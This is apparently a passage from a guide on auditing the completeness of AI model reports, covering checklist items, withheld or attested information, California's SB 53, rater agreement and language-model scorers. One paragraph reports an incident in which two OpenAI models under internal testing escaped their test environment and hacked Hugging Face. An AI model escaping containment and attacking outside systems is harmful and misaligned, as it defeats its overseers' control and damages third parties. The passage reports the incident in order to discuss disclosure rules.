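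The consultation served partly to keep the standard practical. The researchers adjusted it after hearing from companies and outside evaluators about the work involved, and they changed or removed criteria that reviewers flagged as sensitive. They also chose not to penalise companies for omitting sensitive details if an independent party confirms having seen them. Consulting the companies probably made the standard easier to adopt, but it also gave them some influence over the criteria used to score their own reports. An auditor who borrows the list should keep that in mind.

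Finally, five people used a late draft to grade two recent model reports, and the researchers clarified the wording that the graders had found unclear. Anyone writing a new checklist can repeat this step with little effort, and it will probably expose more bad items than another month of discussion.

### Making a vague item precise

McCaslin and colleagues tried to avoid questions that a company could satisfy with an empty sentence. They recommend asking what experience a test's question writers had and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, instead of asking generally how the test was developed.

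The same treatment works for safeguards. A first draft of a checklist might contain this item:

*Does the report describe the safeguards used during testing?*

Suppose a report contains only the sentence "We tested the model with appropriate safeguards in place." A generous rater would answer "yes" and a strict one "no", and neither would be wrong. Three narrower items remove most of the doubt:

1. *For this test, does the report name every type of safeguard that was active, or state that none was?*
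2. *Does the report state whether the testers tried to get around the safeguards?*
3. *Does the report give the number of questions that the model refused to answer?*

The sentence about appropriate safeguards now fails all three items. The rater also needs rules for awkward cases. If no safeguards were active, the second item is not applicable. Both "none" and "14" satisfy the third item, since readers can learn from either answer whether refusals lowered the score.

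Making the items more precise has drawbacks. Safeguards now count three times instead of once in a score that weights every item equally. STREAM avoids this by grouping several details under one criterion with two levels of credit, but raters then have to use more judgement. Narrow items can also be too literal, like those in Gundersen and Kjensmo's survey that gave credit only for particular words. The three items here require facts, which the company can state in its own words.

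### California's legal minimum

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers to publish a "transparency report" before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. A system card that contains the required information is enough. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and carries civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026).

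The text of the law, as published by Counsel Stack (2025), lists seven things every frontier developer must include. Large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) must add four summaries. The right-hand column compares these requirements with the 13 items proposed above for model reports.

| Required content | Who must publish it | Related checklist item |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's website | All | None |
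| A way to contact the developer | All | None |
| Release date | All | None |
| Supported languages | All | None |
| Types of output, such as text or images | All | None |
| Intended uses | All | None |
| General restrictions or conditions on use | All | None |
| Summary of catastrophic risk assessments | Large only | Threat model, in part |
| Summary of their results | Large only | None, since the law specifies no figures |
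| Extent of outside evaluators' involvement | Large only | Outside evaluators, in part |
| Other steps taken under the developer's safety framework | Large only | Release decision, in part |

Even on this generous reading, the legal minimum touches on only three of the 13 items, and none of the eight from the evolutionary computation checklist. A large developer could apparently comply without stating how many times it ran a test, how it prompted the model or how uncertain the score was. A smaller developer need not mention testing at all. A California Assembly committee analysis called the bill a "very light-touch approach", which is about right for the contents of a transparency report. Developers may also redact some material, including trade secrets, if they describe and justify the redaction.

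Besides the transparency report, the law requires large developers to publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they set thresholds for dangerous abilities and how they use assessments when deciding whether to release a model. An auditor who accepts any public source could count this framework, but one who follows STREAM's single-document rule could not. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A checklist doesn't guard against false statements, because a rater marks a false one "yes" as readily as a true one.

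SB 53 may not apply to many of the models that an auditor would want to study. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the act, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. But the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, the company used less than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN's *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports a clarification that this total includes training after the initial run. Anthropic publishes system cards even for models below the threshold, though SB 53 does not seem to require it to.

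Anthropic has been proposing since June 2026 to lower the law's training compute threshold to 10^25, according to IT之家. Companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so an outsider often can't tell which models the law covers. An auditor is better off starting from a list of released models than from the legal definition.

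## Recording what a company withholds

If raters can answer only yes, no or not applicable (NA), a company that skipped a test gets the same "no" as one that ran the test and withheld the result. Suppose a report gives a model's score on a biology test but no score for human experts. The company may never have tested any experts, it may have dropped their result while shortening the report, or it may have withheld the result because it believed it would show potential attackers which steps even experts find hard.

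Readers would want to respond differently depending on why a result is missing. If nobody tested the experts, someone probably should test them. If the company forgot to mention the result, an email might be enough to get it. If the result is secret, readers need someone independent to look at it for them.

Answering NA for information a company withholds doesn't solve the problem, because NA means that the question doesn't apply to the document. A question about a score still applies when the company has the score but doesn't publish it.

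### Five answers instead of three

More answer options let a scorer distinguish these cases as far as an outsider can. The examples in the table all use an item on human experts' scores.

| Answer | When a rater gives it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | The report contains the information, or a statement that there is none | "Twelve virologists averaged 41%", or "We did not test any experts" |
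| Withheld with a reason | The company states that the information exists, that it is not publishing it, and why | "We are not publishing our experts' scores because they would show which steps are hardest" |
| Withheld and attested | In addition, an independent party has published a statement that it saw the information, and what it found | The same sentence, plus a government institute's statement that it saw the scores and that the model did worse than the experts |
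| Absent | The report contains neither the information nor an explanation | No mention of experts |
| Not applicable | The item has no meaning for the test | The test counts how often the model refuses requests |

If a company states that there are no expert scores, the item counts as "reported" because readers then know that none exist. An item is "absent" when the company doesn't mention it, so an outsider can't tell whether the company didn't do the work, forgot to mention it or is hiding it. A company with a good reason for withholding something can get a better answer than "absent" by saying so in one sentence.

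A rater can answer "withheld" only if the report names the information the company left out. "We have omitted some details for security reasons" could apply to anything missing from any report, so a rater who accepted it would have to change every "absent" to "withheld". If the company names the information but gives no reason, the rater can still answer "withheld", record the reason as "none given", and give the item no credit in any version of the score.

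### What companies can publish instead

Companies have four main reasons for withholding details of their tests. For each, they can usually publish something less revealing that still helps readers.

| Reason | Example of an affected item | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Effort spent on elicitation | Hours of work, and general methods such as giving the model tools |
| Hazardous information | Sample question | The question with the dangerous details blacked out |
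| Security | How testers got past the safeguards | Whether they succeeded, and whether the company has fixed the weakness |
| Keeping questions out of training data | The test questions | Their number and origin, and one example |

STREAM accepts a sample question with major parts redacted if readers can still see how complex the task is. In an example that McCaslin and colleagues invented, the question asks for a laboratory protocol, and black bars hide the pathogen, the genes and the procedure. Readers still learn that the hidden procedure has four steps and takes up about 600 words, so the test requires more than recalling a fact. They also learn that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty. STREAM gives full credit only if the company states in its report whether the sample is representative, which it can do without revealing anything dangerous.

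Some reasons for withholding information are temporary. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI companies, suggests in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* that developers keep an exploitable weakness private until they have fixed it, or for a set period such as 12 months. Test questions also become safe to publish once the company stops using the test, unless the questions are hazardous in themselves. An auditor can therefore write a recheck date next to a withheld item.

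Claims of trade secrecy are harder to judge than claims of danger. A biologist can often tell from a general description whether a protocol would be dangerous, but an outsider rarely knows what a competitor would learn from a company's elicitation methods. If those methods could also help people misuse the model, the rater should record both reasons for withholding them.

### The industry's three tiers

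The Frontier Model Forum sorts information from biological safety tests by who should see it.

| Tier | Audience | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general methods, participants' expertise, main findings, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Fully specified threat models, detailed methods and analysis, techniques for enhancing the model |
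| 3 | The developer and others who need the information to act, such as a government agency | Exploitable weaknesses, details of training data, private test sets |

The tiers are preliminary advice drawn from discussions among experts and member companies. They mostly match STREAM on what should be public, but differ on elicitation. The Forum puts techniques for enhancing a model in the second tier, though it notes in a footnote that many experts wanted them in the first. A company that followed the guidance cautiously might publish only the hours its testers spent. It would then probably miss STREAM's elicitation criterion, which requires enough detail for readers to judge whether a low score reflects a weak model or poor elicitation.

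The tier can also depend on the test result. If a test shows that a model has crossed a danger threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. A company's completeness score could therefore be lower for a more dangerous model, even if the company reports on it just as carefully.

According to the Forum, some experts want more openness when a company claims that its model *lacks* a dangerous ability. There is less to hide, and the public is relying on the claim. By the same logic, a withheld elicitation method deserves more suspicion when a company reports that its model lacks a dangerous ability than when it reports that the model has one.

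### Credit for attested omissions

STREAM does not penalise a company for omitting sensitive information if the company confirms in its model report that it shared this specific information with an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party then provides an attestation about it. McCaslin and colleagues recommend including the attestation in the report, in keeping with their rule that everything should be in one document.

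Raters should match each withheld item to a specific attestation that covers it, and leave the rest as "withheld with a reason". Suppose a company leaves out a description of its elicitation settings, and an institute writes, "We had access to the model before release and discussed the results with the company." Raters can't use this to credit the missing description, because the institute may never have seen the settings. They could use a statement such as "We reviewed the prompts and computing limits for the laboratory troubleshooting test and found them comparable to our own."

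McCaslin and colleagues identify some criteria for which companies will probably need attestations, but companies may use them elsewhere if they reasonably believe that publishing the information would not be in the public interest. It is less clear whether a purely commercial secret qualifies. One of STREAM's goals is to avoid making companies reveal proprietary methods, but keeping a technique from rivals mainly benefits the company. Auditors could accept an attestation whatever the reason for secrecy, since the company earns credit for letting someone see the withheld information.

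An item still counts as attested when the attestation is unfavourable, such as when the institute found the elicitation weak, because completeness measures disclosure, not quality. The auditor should print the finding next to the score so that readers don't mistake the credit for approval.

### What the law lets companies redact

California's SB 53 lets developers redact the documents it requires them to publish. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), a redaction must be necessary to protect the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the character of the redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

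A rater can use such a justification to answer "withheld with a reason". But developers only have to justify redactions. If a developer leaves the number of runs out of its summary, as the law seems to allow, it doesn't have to explain why. The rater then has to answer "absent", and readers can't tell whether the developer withheld the number deliberately or forgot to include it.

The section on redactions contains no procedure for challenging one. An unnecessary redaction would presumably break the law, but an official would first have to suspect what it hid. Under the five-year rule, the evidence should at least still exist if someone with the authority to see it asks.

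The European Union relies more on its regulator. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter send a full model report to the European Commission's AI Office. They publish a summarised version if needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would undermine their safeguards. The AI Office may therefore have information that is missing from the public version. This alone doesn't make the information attested, because the public doesn't know whether the office has examined it or what it concluded.

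According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), New York and Illinois have joined California in enacting oversight laws for frontier AI that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California also passed two AI auditing laws in 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813, which create a state-recognised framework with independent verification organisations, as WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) explains. These organisations might eventually supply attestations if companies let them see the withheld material.

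### The trade-secret dispute

A company can treat almost any useful fact as a trade secret, as long as it is secret and commercially valuable because it is secret. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, argues that trade secrets could include a model's architecture, its training data, the computing power behind it and knowledge of what doesn't work. Even the fact that a company is pursuing some ability might qualify.

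Shortly before SB 53 became law, Hattingh wrote about draft bills in four states, including California, and saw two dangers in their exemptions for trade secrets. First, a genuine secret may be exactly what the public needs to know. He imagined a company that invents a very efficient safety test, which any competitor could copy after hearing the basic idea. The company could redact the entire procedure and still comply, leaving readers unable to judge whether the test works. Second, he saw a danger that companies will redact information with only a weak claim to secrecy, because nobody will challenge them.

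He proposed two changes. Under the first, companies could not cite trade secrecy to redact information the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks, though they could still redact it for public safety or national security. Under the second, companies would have to submit their redactions to the state's attorney general, who could contest them after hearing the company's side. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals and several states' rules on fracking already allow challenges of this kind. SB 53's provision on redactions contains neither change.

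Hattingh also worries that generous exemptions will be hard to withdraw. American law can treat trade secrets as property, which the government may not take without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court protected data that Monsanto had submitted under a promise of secrecy, but not data it submitted later without one. If AI companies spend years developing methods under laws that always protect their secrets, they may be able to argue that they relied on this protection.

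The AI company xAI has challenged California's AB 2013 in court. The law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted material. It has no exception for trade secrets and applies to models released since 2022.

*xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) describes xAI's case against a disclosure law as of January 2026. xAI argued that its choice of datasets and how it used them were valuable trade secrets, which it protected with security measures and confidentiality agreements. It said that publishing them would destroy their value, so the law amounted to taking its property. It also doubted that the public would understand or care about the details, and argued that the law compelled speech and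 was too vague to follow.

Hattingh thinks the property claim is weak because a general summary reveals so little. A company can say that it filters its data without describing the filter. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their summaries. He concedes some points to xAI, including that companies can't now opt out of a rule about models they have already released, and that disclosure to a regulator might satisfy part of the public interest.

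He expects SB 53 to be safer from such lawsuits, partly because it concerns catastrophic risks and partly because it exempts trade secrets. That exemption also lets companies withhold a great deal.

The companies' case for secrecy is stronger than the lawsuit alone suggests. Competitors read these reports, and a company can't take back a technique or a dangerous protocol after publishing it. A law requiring full details of every test could also give companies a reason to run fewer tests. According to IT之家, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged that publishing information about Claude's training compute had a competitive downside, but he thought the subject had become too important to keep secret. His decision suggests that the downside is real but that a company can sometimes tolerate it.

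Courts are more willing to protect a recipe than a general description, and raters can be similarly sceptical of claims to secrecy. A novel elicitation method is plausibly worth copying, but it is much harder to see what a rival would gain from knowing that a company ran a test five times, or that the confidence interval was eight points wide. If a company calls such facts trade secrets, the rater should still answer "withheld with a reason", but the auditor should quote the reason so that readers can judge it.

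### One report, four scores

Suppose an auditor checks a report against a 40-item checklist and every item applies. The report contains the information for 18 items. The company withholds the information for another 12 and gives a reason each time, and an independent institute attests that it has seen the information for five of these. The remaining ten items are absent. The completeness score depends on how the auditor treats the 12 withheld items.

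| Treatment of withheld items | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All count as "no" | 18 ÷ 40 | 0.45 |
| Attested items count as "yes", the rest as "no" | (18 + 5) ÷ 40 | 0.575 |
| All count as NA | 18 ÷ (18 + 10) | 0.64 |
| All count as "yes" | (18 + 12) ÷ 40 | 0.75 |

The first score counts information that the public can read. The second also counts information that an independent party has seen, which is similar to STREAM's rule. The fourth counts information as published whenever the company claims it must be kept secret.

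Marking withheld items as NA is the easiest rule to exploit, because NA items are left out of the total. A company that reported two items and withheld the other 38 would score 2/2, or 1.00.

The company in the example could also raise its score without publishing any more of the requested information. Suppose the information behind the ten absent items exists, and the company adds ten sentences explaining why it is secret. The report then has 22 withheld items and no absent ones. The NA score rises from 0.64 to 1.00, and the most generous score rises from 0.75 to 1.00. The other two stay at 0.45 and 0.575, because readers have no more of the requested information than before and nobody independent has examined the newly withheld information.

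Those ten sentences still have some value because readers now know that the information exists. The auditor can show this without overstating it by publishing a range, which would be 0.45 to 0.75 before the change and 0.45 to 1.00 after it. The lower end can rise only if the company publishes more, and the width is the share of items it withholds. The auditor should also report 0.575, the score with attested items credited, to show how much of the range rests on more than the company's word.

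The choice of scoring rule can also change which of two companies ranks higher. Suppose a second company reports 24 of the same 40 items, withholds nothing and leaves 16 absent. It scores 0.60 under every rule. It scores higher than the first company if withheld items count as "no" or if only attested ones get credit, and lower under the other two rules. If an auditor published only one of these scores for each company, the ranking would depend on how far the auditor chose to trust the first company.

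### When the secret decides whether a law applies

Some withheld facts determine which questions an auditor should ask. One is the amount of compute used to train a model, because SB 53's reporting requirements apply only above 10^26 training operations. Suppose a large developer publishes the seven basic facts that the law requires but none of the four summaries about catastrophic risk. If its model is above the threshold, the report contains 7 of the 11 required items and scores 0.64, but if the model is below it, all 11 items are NA and the report has no score. An auditor who doesn't know the training compute can't tell whether the company broke the law or published more than the law required.

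Outside estimates of training compute are a poor substitute for a company's own figures. On November 30, 2026, former Trump administration adviser David Sacks associated leading frontier models with roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's record of how well its models predict text before their later training, a kind of data that he said companies rarely share. The same day, Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models were below the threshold, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the figures. An auditor who relied on outside estimates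 could have marked a company down for missing items that the law didn't require.

Anthropic wrote "most" without naming the models, so the disclosure still doesn't settle the matter for any particular one. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post about the disclosure, pointed out that the Fable and Mythos models could still be above the threshold. A rater scoring the system card for one of those models couldn't use Anthropic's statement to mark training compute as "reported".

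An incident in July 2026 raised a similar problem outside model reports. Two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incident triggered none of the disclosure rules in SB 53, California's AI safety law, and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the incident didn't meet the law's reporting threshold.

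The companies have responded to this gap differently. OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. McCandlish instead blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold, according to IT之家. OpenAI could help outsiders judge his explanation by stating whether the two models exceeded that threshold.

A company could settle whether the legal items apply by stating whether it trained each model with more than 10^26 operations, which would reveal far less to competitors than the exact figure. If the company won't publish even that, an independent party could attest to it. Until one of them does, an auditor should mark the legal items "applicability unknown" and give the result both with and without them.

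## Scoring by people and by language models

Two careful people can read the same page of a model report and answer a checklist item differently, so an auditor needs a procedure for catching these differences before publishing the score. Language models can now answer the same items for a few cents per report, but they also make mistakes, and an auditor can estimate how many only by comparing their answers with people's.

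### Two raters and a written record

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the spring 2025 model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. All three researchers had helped write STREAM and had its detailed scoring rules. They still felt that some subjective judgement was unavoidable, so they based the scoring on written reasons and more than one opinion.

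For most tests, two of the three researchers worked separately. Each took the parts of a criterion in turn, noted the text, table or figure relevant to each part, and decided whether the report contained that part. They then marked the whole criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, with a short explanation. For lack of time, only one researcher scored the Gemini report at this stage. All three then met and reviewed every judgement, settling disagreements by consensus where they could and by majority vote in a few cases. They sent each company's safety team a summary with the reasons and considered any objections before finalising the scores.

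Disagreements are much easier to settle when raters note the evidence for their answers. If one rater answers "yes" for the number of runs and cites page 140, the other can check that page. If the second rater overlooked the passage, they can change their answer. If the two read the rule differently, the rule needs clarifying and the raters should recheck the reports they have already scored. A "no" is harder to document because there is no passage to cite, but a rater can record which sections they searched.

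Raters should also save the answers they gave before meeting to resolve disagreements, because the initial agreement rate can't be calculated from the final answers. Reed and colleagues don't report this rate. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), two team members independently scored 100 indicators for each of 13 companies and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 answers, up from about 85% in both earlier editions.

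They then gave every company a week to respond to its initial scores, and many followed up with long email exchanges and meetings. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures for 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.71 points to 40.69. The rise came partly from new disclosures and partly from information the scorers had missed.

However, a company has little reason to point out that a "yes" was too generous, so it will identify information that the raters overlooked but leave most undeserved credit in place. To balance this, the auditor can have someone recheck a random sample of the yeses at the same time.

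### Agreement beyond chance

Percentage agreement flatters raters when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means the raters agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance.

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: yes | 60 | 10 |
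| Rater A: no | 10 | 20 |

The two raters agree on 80 of the 100 items, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each rater answers "yes" 70% of the time. If they answered at random in those proportions, they would both say "yes" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the items and "no" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.52.

If each rater instead answers "yes" to 90 items, and both answer "yes" to the same 80 items and never both answer "no", observed agreement is still 0.80, but chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa is −0.11. These raters agree as often as the first pair, but they would be useless for finding the few reports that omit something.

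The published figures for the transparency index allow a rough estimate of its kappa. Before the companies responded, the average score was about 31 out of 100. If both scorers awarded points at that rate, they would agree by chance about 57% of the time, and their 89.4% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.75. By the usual convention, a kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial".

Kappa doesn't measure whether the raters are right. Two people who both give credit for empty sentences can have a kappa of 1.

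### How RECAP scores a paper

Da Ros and colleagues built a system called RECAP that fills in their checklist for evolutionary computation papers automatically, and they compared its answers with their own manual ones. It uses GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that they chose for its balance of cost and performance. RECAP works in five steps:

1. A program converts the PDF to plain text and leaves out the figures and tables. The researchers reasoned that in a well-written paper the captions explain enough.
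2. For each checklist item, the model receives a prompt with the criteria for each possible answer, followed by the full text of the paper. The checklist has 41 items, so the model reads the same paper dozens of times.
3. The model returns "yes", "no" or NA in a fixed format with a brief explanation. The researchers warn that the explanation may not reflect how the model arrived at the answer, though it can help people spot errors.
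4. For items about artifacts, the program follows the links in the paper, downloads the repositories into an isolated environment and adds the first 1,000 tokens (word fragments) of each file to the prompt.
5. The program tries to run the code for up to five minutes. If it runs, the answer is "yes", and if it produces errors, the answer is "no".

The researchers used the model to find information and kept reasoning to a minimum, hoping to reduce made-up answers. Some of them worked on RECAP and others on the manual scoring, so that the human answers could not shape the prompts. But this separation also allowed the two groups to apply different standards to the same item.

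### How often RECAP was right

RECAP matched the human answers on an average of 76.8% of items per paper, with a median of 79.5% and a kappa of 0.67. Da Ros and colleagues compare this accuracy with the 33% expected from random guessing among three answers.

A better comparison is a scorer that gives each item its most common answer without reading the paper, such as "yes" for the number of runs and "no" for the seeds. It would be right about 73% of the time on the twelve items in the earlier table of reporting rates. The comparison is rough because those items are not a random selection, but it makes 76.8% much less impressive. The overall kappa only partly corrects for this, because it pools all the items when it estimates chance agreement, so kappa for a single item is more informative. RECAP's kappa exceeded 0.60, with accuracy above 0.90, on several well-defined items, including pseudocode,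 hardware and the number of runs.

The paper also misinterprets kappa by equating a kappa of 0.67 with disagreement on about 33% of the answers. Kappa is already corrected for chance agreement, so subtracting it from 1 doesn't give the rate of disagreement. An accuracy of 76.8% implies disagreement on about 23%. That accuracy is compatible with a kappa of 0.67 if chance agreement was about 0.30, since (0.768 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30) = 0.67.

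When the researchers treated "no" and NA as the same answer, kappa rose to 0.75. They conclude that much of the disagreement was about this distinction rather than whether the information was there. Confusing the two doesn't change a count of yeses, but it does change a completeness score, which counts a "no" against the paper and ignores an NA. A paper with 13 yeses and 8 noes scores 0.62. If the scorer turns two of its NAs into noes, the score falls to 13/23, or 0.57, even though every "yes" is correct. RECAP tended slightly toward this error, giving too many noes and too few NAs.

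RECAP was least accurate (0.16) at judging whether a paper specified the instances used for tuning. Its accuracy was also low for test instances (0.39) and the tuning budget (0.46). Da Ros and colleagues attribute the low accuracy on tuning and test instances to leniency. RECAP gave credit for general statements, such as the proportion of instances set aside for testing, which the human raters did not accept.

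Their error counts support this explanation for test instances, where 77 errors swapped "yes" and "no", but fit it poorly for tuning instances. With 155 papers, an accuracy of 0.16 means about 130 errors. In 104 of these, "no" was confused with NA, so RECAP and the human rater disagreed about whether the item applied to the paper. Crediting vague statements can therefore account for at most about 26 errors.

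It's hard to tell how much better any scorer could do on these items. Da Ros and colleagues treat their manual answers as a reference, not the truth, and acknowledge that some of RECAP's apparent errors may be reasonable alternative readings. They don't report how often two of their own raters agreed. A kappa of 0.67 is about as good as a person if two people would reach only 0.70 on this checklist, but much worse if they would reach 0.90.

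### Large repositories and five-minute runs

RECAP could not process 13 of the 168 papers, because their repositories had so many files that even the first 1,000 tokens of each file together exceeded the model's limit. This loss was not random, because it removed papers with large repositories, whose researchers had probably shared a lot. Only about 37 papers in the study had code or data that a reader could open. If the 13 are among them, the automated results are missing about a third of that group. If all 13 had source code, leaving them out would lower the share of papers with source code from 20% to about 14%.

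The five-minute limit on running code is also severe, since many optimisation experiments take longer and the human raters had two hours. An automated system can be more persistent, as *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026) showed with artifacts from computer security papers. It used an agent, a language model that can issue commands and respond to the results. The agent installs the software and uses any error messages to try fixes until the code runs or the model has no more to suggest.

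In an earlier study, people spent more than eight person-years testing such artifacts by hand. The agent set up 28% of the artifacts that those people had been able to run, so it would leave 72 of every 100 working artifacts unconfirmed. When such a system reports success, that is good evidence that the code runs, but a person should check the artifacts it fails to set up.

### Votes, searches and newer checkers

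*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) uses automated scoring to assess the public documentation of AI models. For each topic in its framework, such as jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards), a program writes search queries and collects passages from model cards, blog posts and other public sources. Three language models independently label the documentation as "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the majority decides. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3 in total.

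Voting helps if the models make independent mistakes. Three voters that are each right 80% of the time on a yes/no question will produce the right majority about 90% of the time. But all three voters in the Atlas receive the same search results, so if the search misses a passage, they can all wrongly conclude that it is absent. They may also all accept vague statements too readily. With three possible labels, each voter can choose a different one, and the paper gives no rule for that case.

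Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison with human raters. They describe the pipeline as validated because it ran on documentation for many kinds of models, including closed and open-source ones. This shows that the pipeline produces answers for varied documentation, but not how many are correct.

Wan and colleagues used an agent only to find information. Six of their 13 companies had not submitted a report, so team members and an agent built on Claude 4 searched those companies' public documents in parallel. On average, the agent missed information that the team members had found on 8 indicators per company, and found additional information on 13.

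The agent did best where short pieces of information were scattered over many pages, such as details of how customers use a model. It did worse on training data and computing, which the researchers think require reading a few documents in depth. Scoring a single long system card is more like the second task. People mainly overlooked things, while the agent also returned material that only looked relevant, so the team reviewed everything it found.

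*ARA* (Riehl, Marin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the checklist with a diagram. The system extracts a paper's data sources, methods, experiments and results, connects them, and grades each one from 1 (missing) to 4 (enough detail to rebuild it). On 213 articles from a journal of reproduction studies, its grades were about one point higher than the human grades. Some gap is unsurprising, because the human grades came from attempts to reproduce the work, which can run into problems that aren't visible in the text.

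The main result in *ARA* is an accuracy of about 61% on three benchmarks, but this can't simply be the share of grades that matched the human grades. For data sources, *ARA* reports an accuracy of 62% and an average difference of 1.32 points from the human grades. If 62% had matched exactly, the other 38% would have to be off by about 3.5 points on average, but the largest possible difference is three points. The researchers may have treated each of the four grades as a separate yes/no question and averaged the results, but random guessing would score 62.5% on that measure.

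Their system gives steady results. With the model the researchers preferred, the overall score typically varied by only 0.03 between repeated runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Repeating runs is a useful check, but it would not reveal a scorer that is always too generous by the same amount.

| Scorer | Material | Comparison with people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP (Da Ros and colleagues) | Paper text and linked repositories | 155 papers | 76.8% accuracy, kappa 0.67 |
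| Atlas (Mamirov and colleagues) | Web search results | None reported | Unknown |
| Search agent (Wan and colleagues) | Companies' public documents | Six companies | Missed information on 8 indicators per company, added some on 13 |
| ARA (Riehl and colleagues) | Paper text | 213 articles | About one point too generous on a four-point scale |
| Artifact toolkit (Heye and colleagues) | Paper, instructions and code | Several hundred security papers | Over 72% accuracy on whether work is reproducible |

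### Correcting a lenient scorer

An auditor who knows how often an automated scorer makes each kind of mistake can correct the reporting rates it produces. Suppose people check a sample of answers and find that the scorer correctly marks 90% of the true yeses and 70% of the true noes, but marks the other 30% of the noes as yes. Across all the reports, it gives a reporting rate of 0.60 for an item.

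In 100 reports with a true rate of 0.50, the scorer would find 45 of the 50 true yeses and wrongly credit 15 of the 50 true noes, which makes 60. The general formula is:

true rate = (observed rate + share of noes recognised − 1) ÷ (share of yeses recognised + share of noes recognised − 1)

Here the correction gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 0.50. Epidemiologists correct disease rates the same way when a screening test is imperfect.

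Without the correction, items also look more alike than they are. With these error rates, an item that 80% of reports contain would appear to be in 78%, and one that 30% contain would appear to be in 48%. The gap shrinks from 50 percentage points to 30, and the rates are most overestimated for the items that companies most often leave out.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the sample used to estimate the error rates. If the auditor estimated the 70% from 50 true noes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 83%, and the corrected rate could be from 0.36 to 0.59 even if the 90% were exact. The auditor also has to estimate the error rates on the same item and in similar documents. RECAP was very reliable on pseudocode and poor on test instances, so one average error rate for the whole checklist would overcorrect some items and undercorrect others. Confusion between "no"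 and NA needs a separate check, because the formula assumes that the auditor knows which reports the item applies to.

The formula also can't be used to identify which 15 reports received undeserved credit. It can correct the rate for a field with hundreds of papers, but not the score of one company's system card. Only a few dozen important model reports come out each year, so it makes more sense for people to check the language model's answers one by one.

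### Long reports with results in charts

Leaving out figures and tables, as RECAP does, would be a bigger problem for model reports than for short papers. Google DeepMind presented Gemini 2.5 Pro's chemical and biological results in a chart, and Reed and colleagues gave the report credit for labelled confidence intervals for a virology test. If those intervals appear only in the chart, a scorer working from extracted text would mark them absent. The auditor can avoid this by giving the scoring model images of the pages. Eight of the 13 flagship models that Wan and colleagues studied in 2025 accepted images.

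If the auditor scores each test separately, a scorer that receives the whole of a long card can also credit details to the wrong test. In a 300-page card, for example, a sentence about "ten runs per question" may describe a test 40 pages away. It is safer to have the model first list every test and the pages that cover it, and to have a person check this list. The model then answers each checklist item from the relevant pages and any sections that apply to all the tests.

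Those shared sections are easy to miss. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is available as a PDF and as a long series of web pages, which put the tests of biological capabilities and the biological threat model on separate pages. A program that downloaded only the page with the tests would wrongly mark the threat model as absent. The card also has a change log, which an auditor should save with the PDF.

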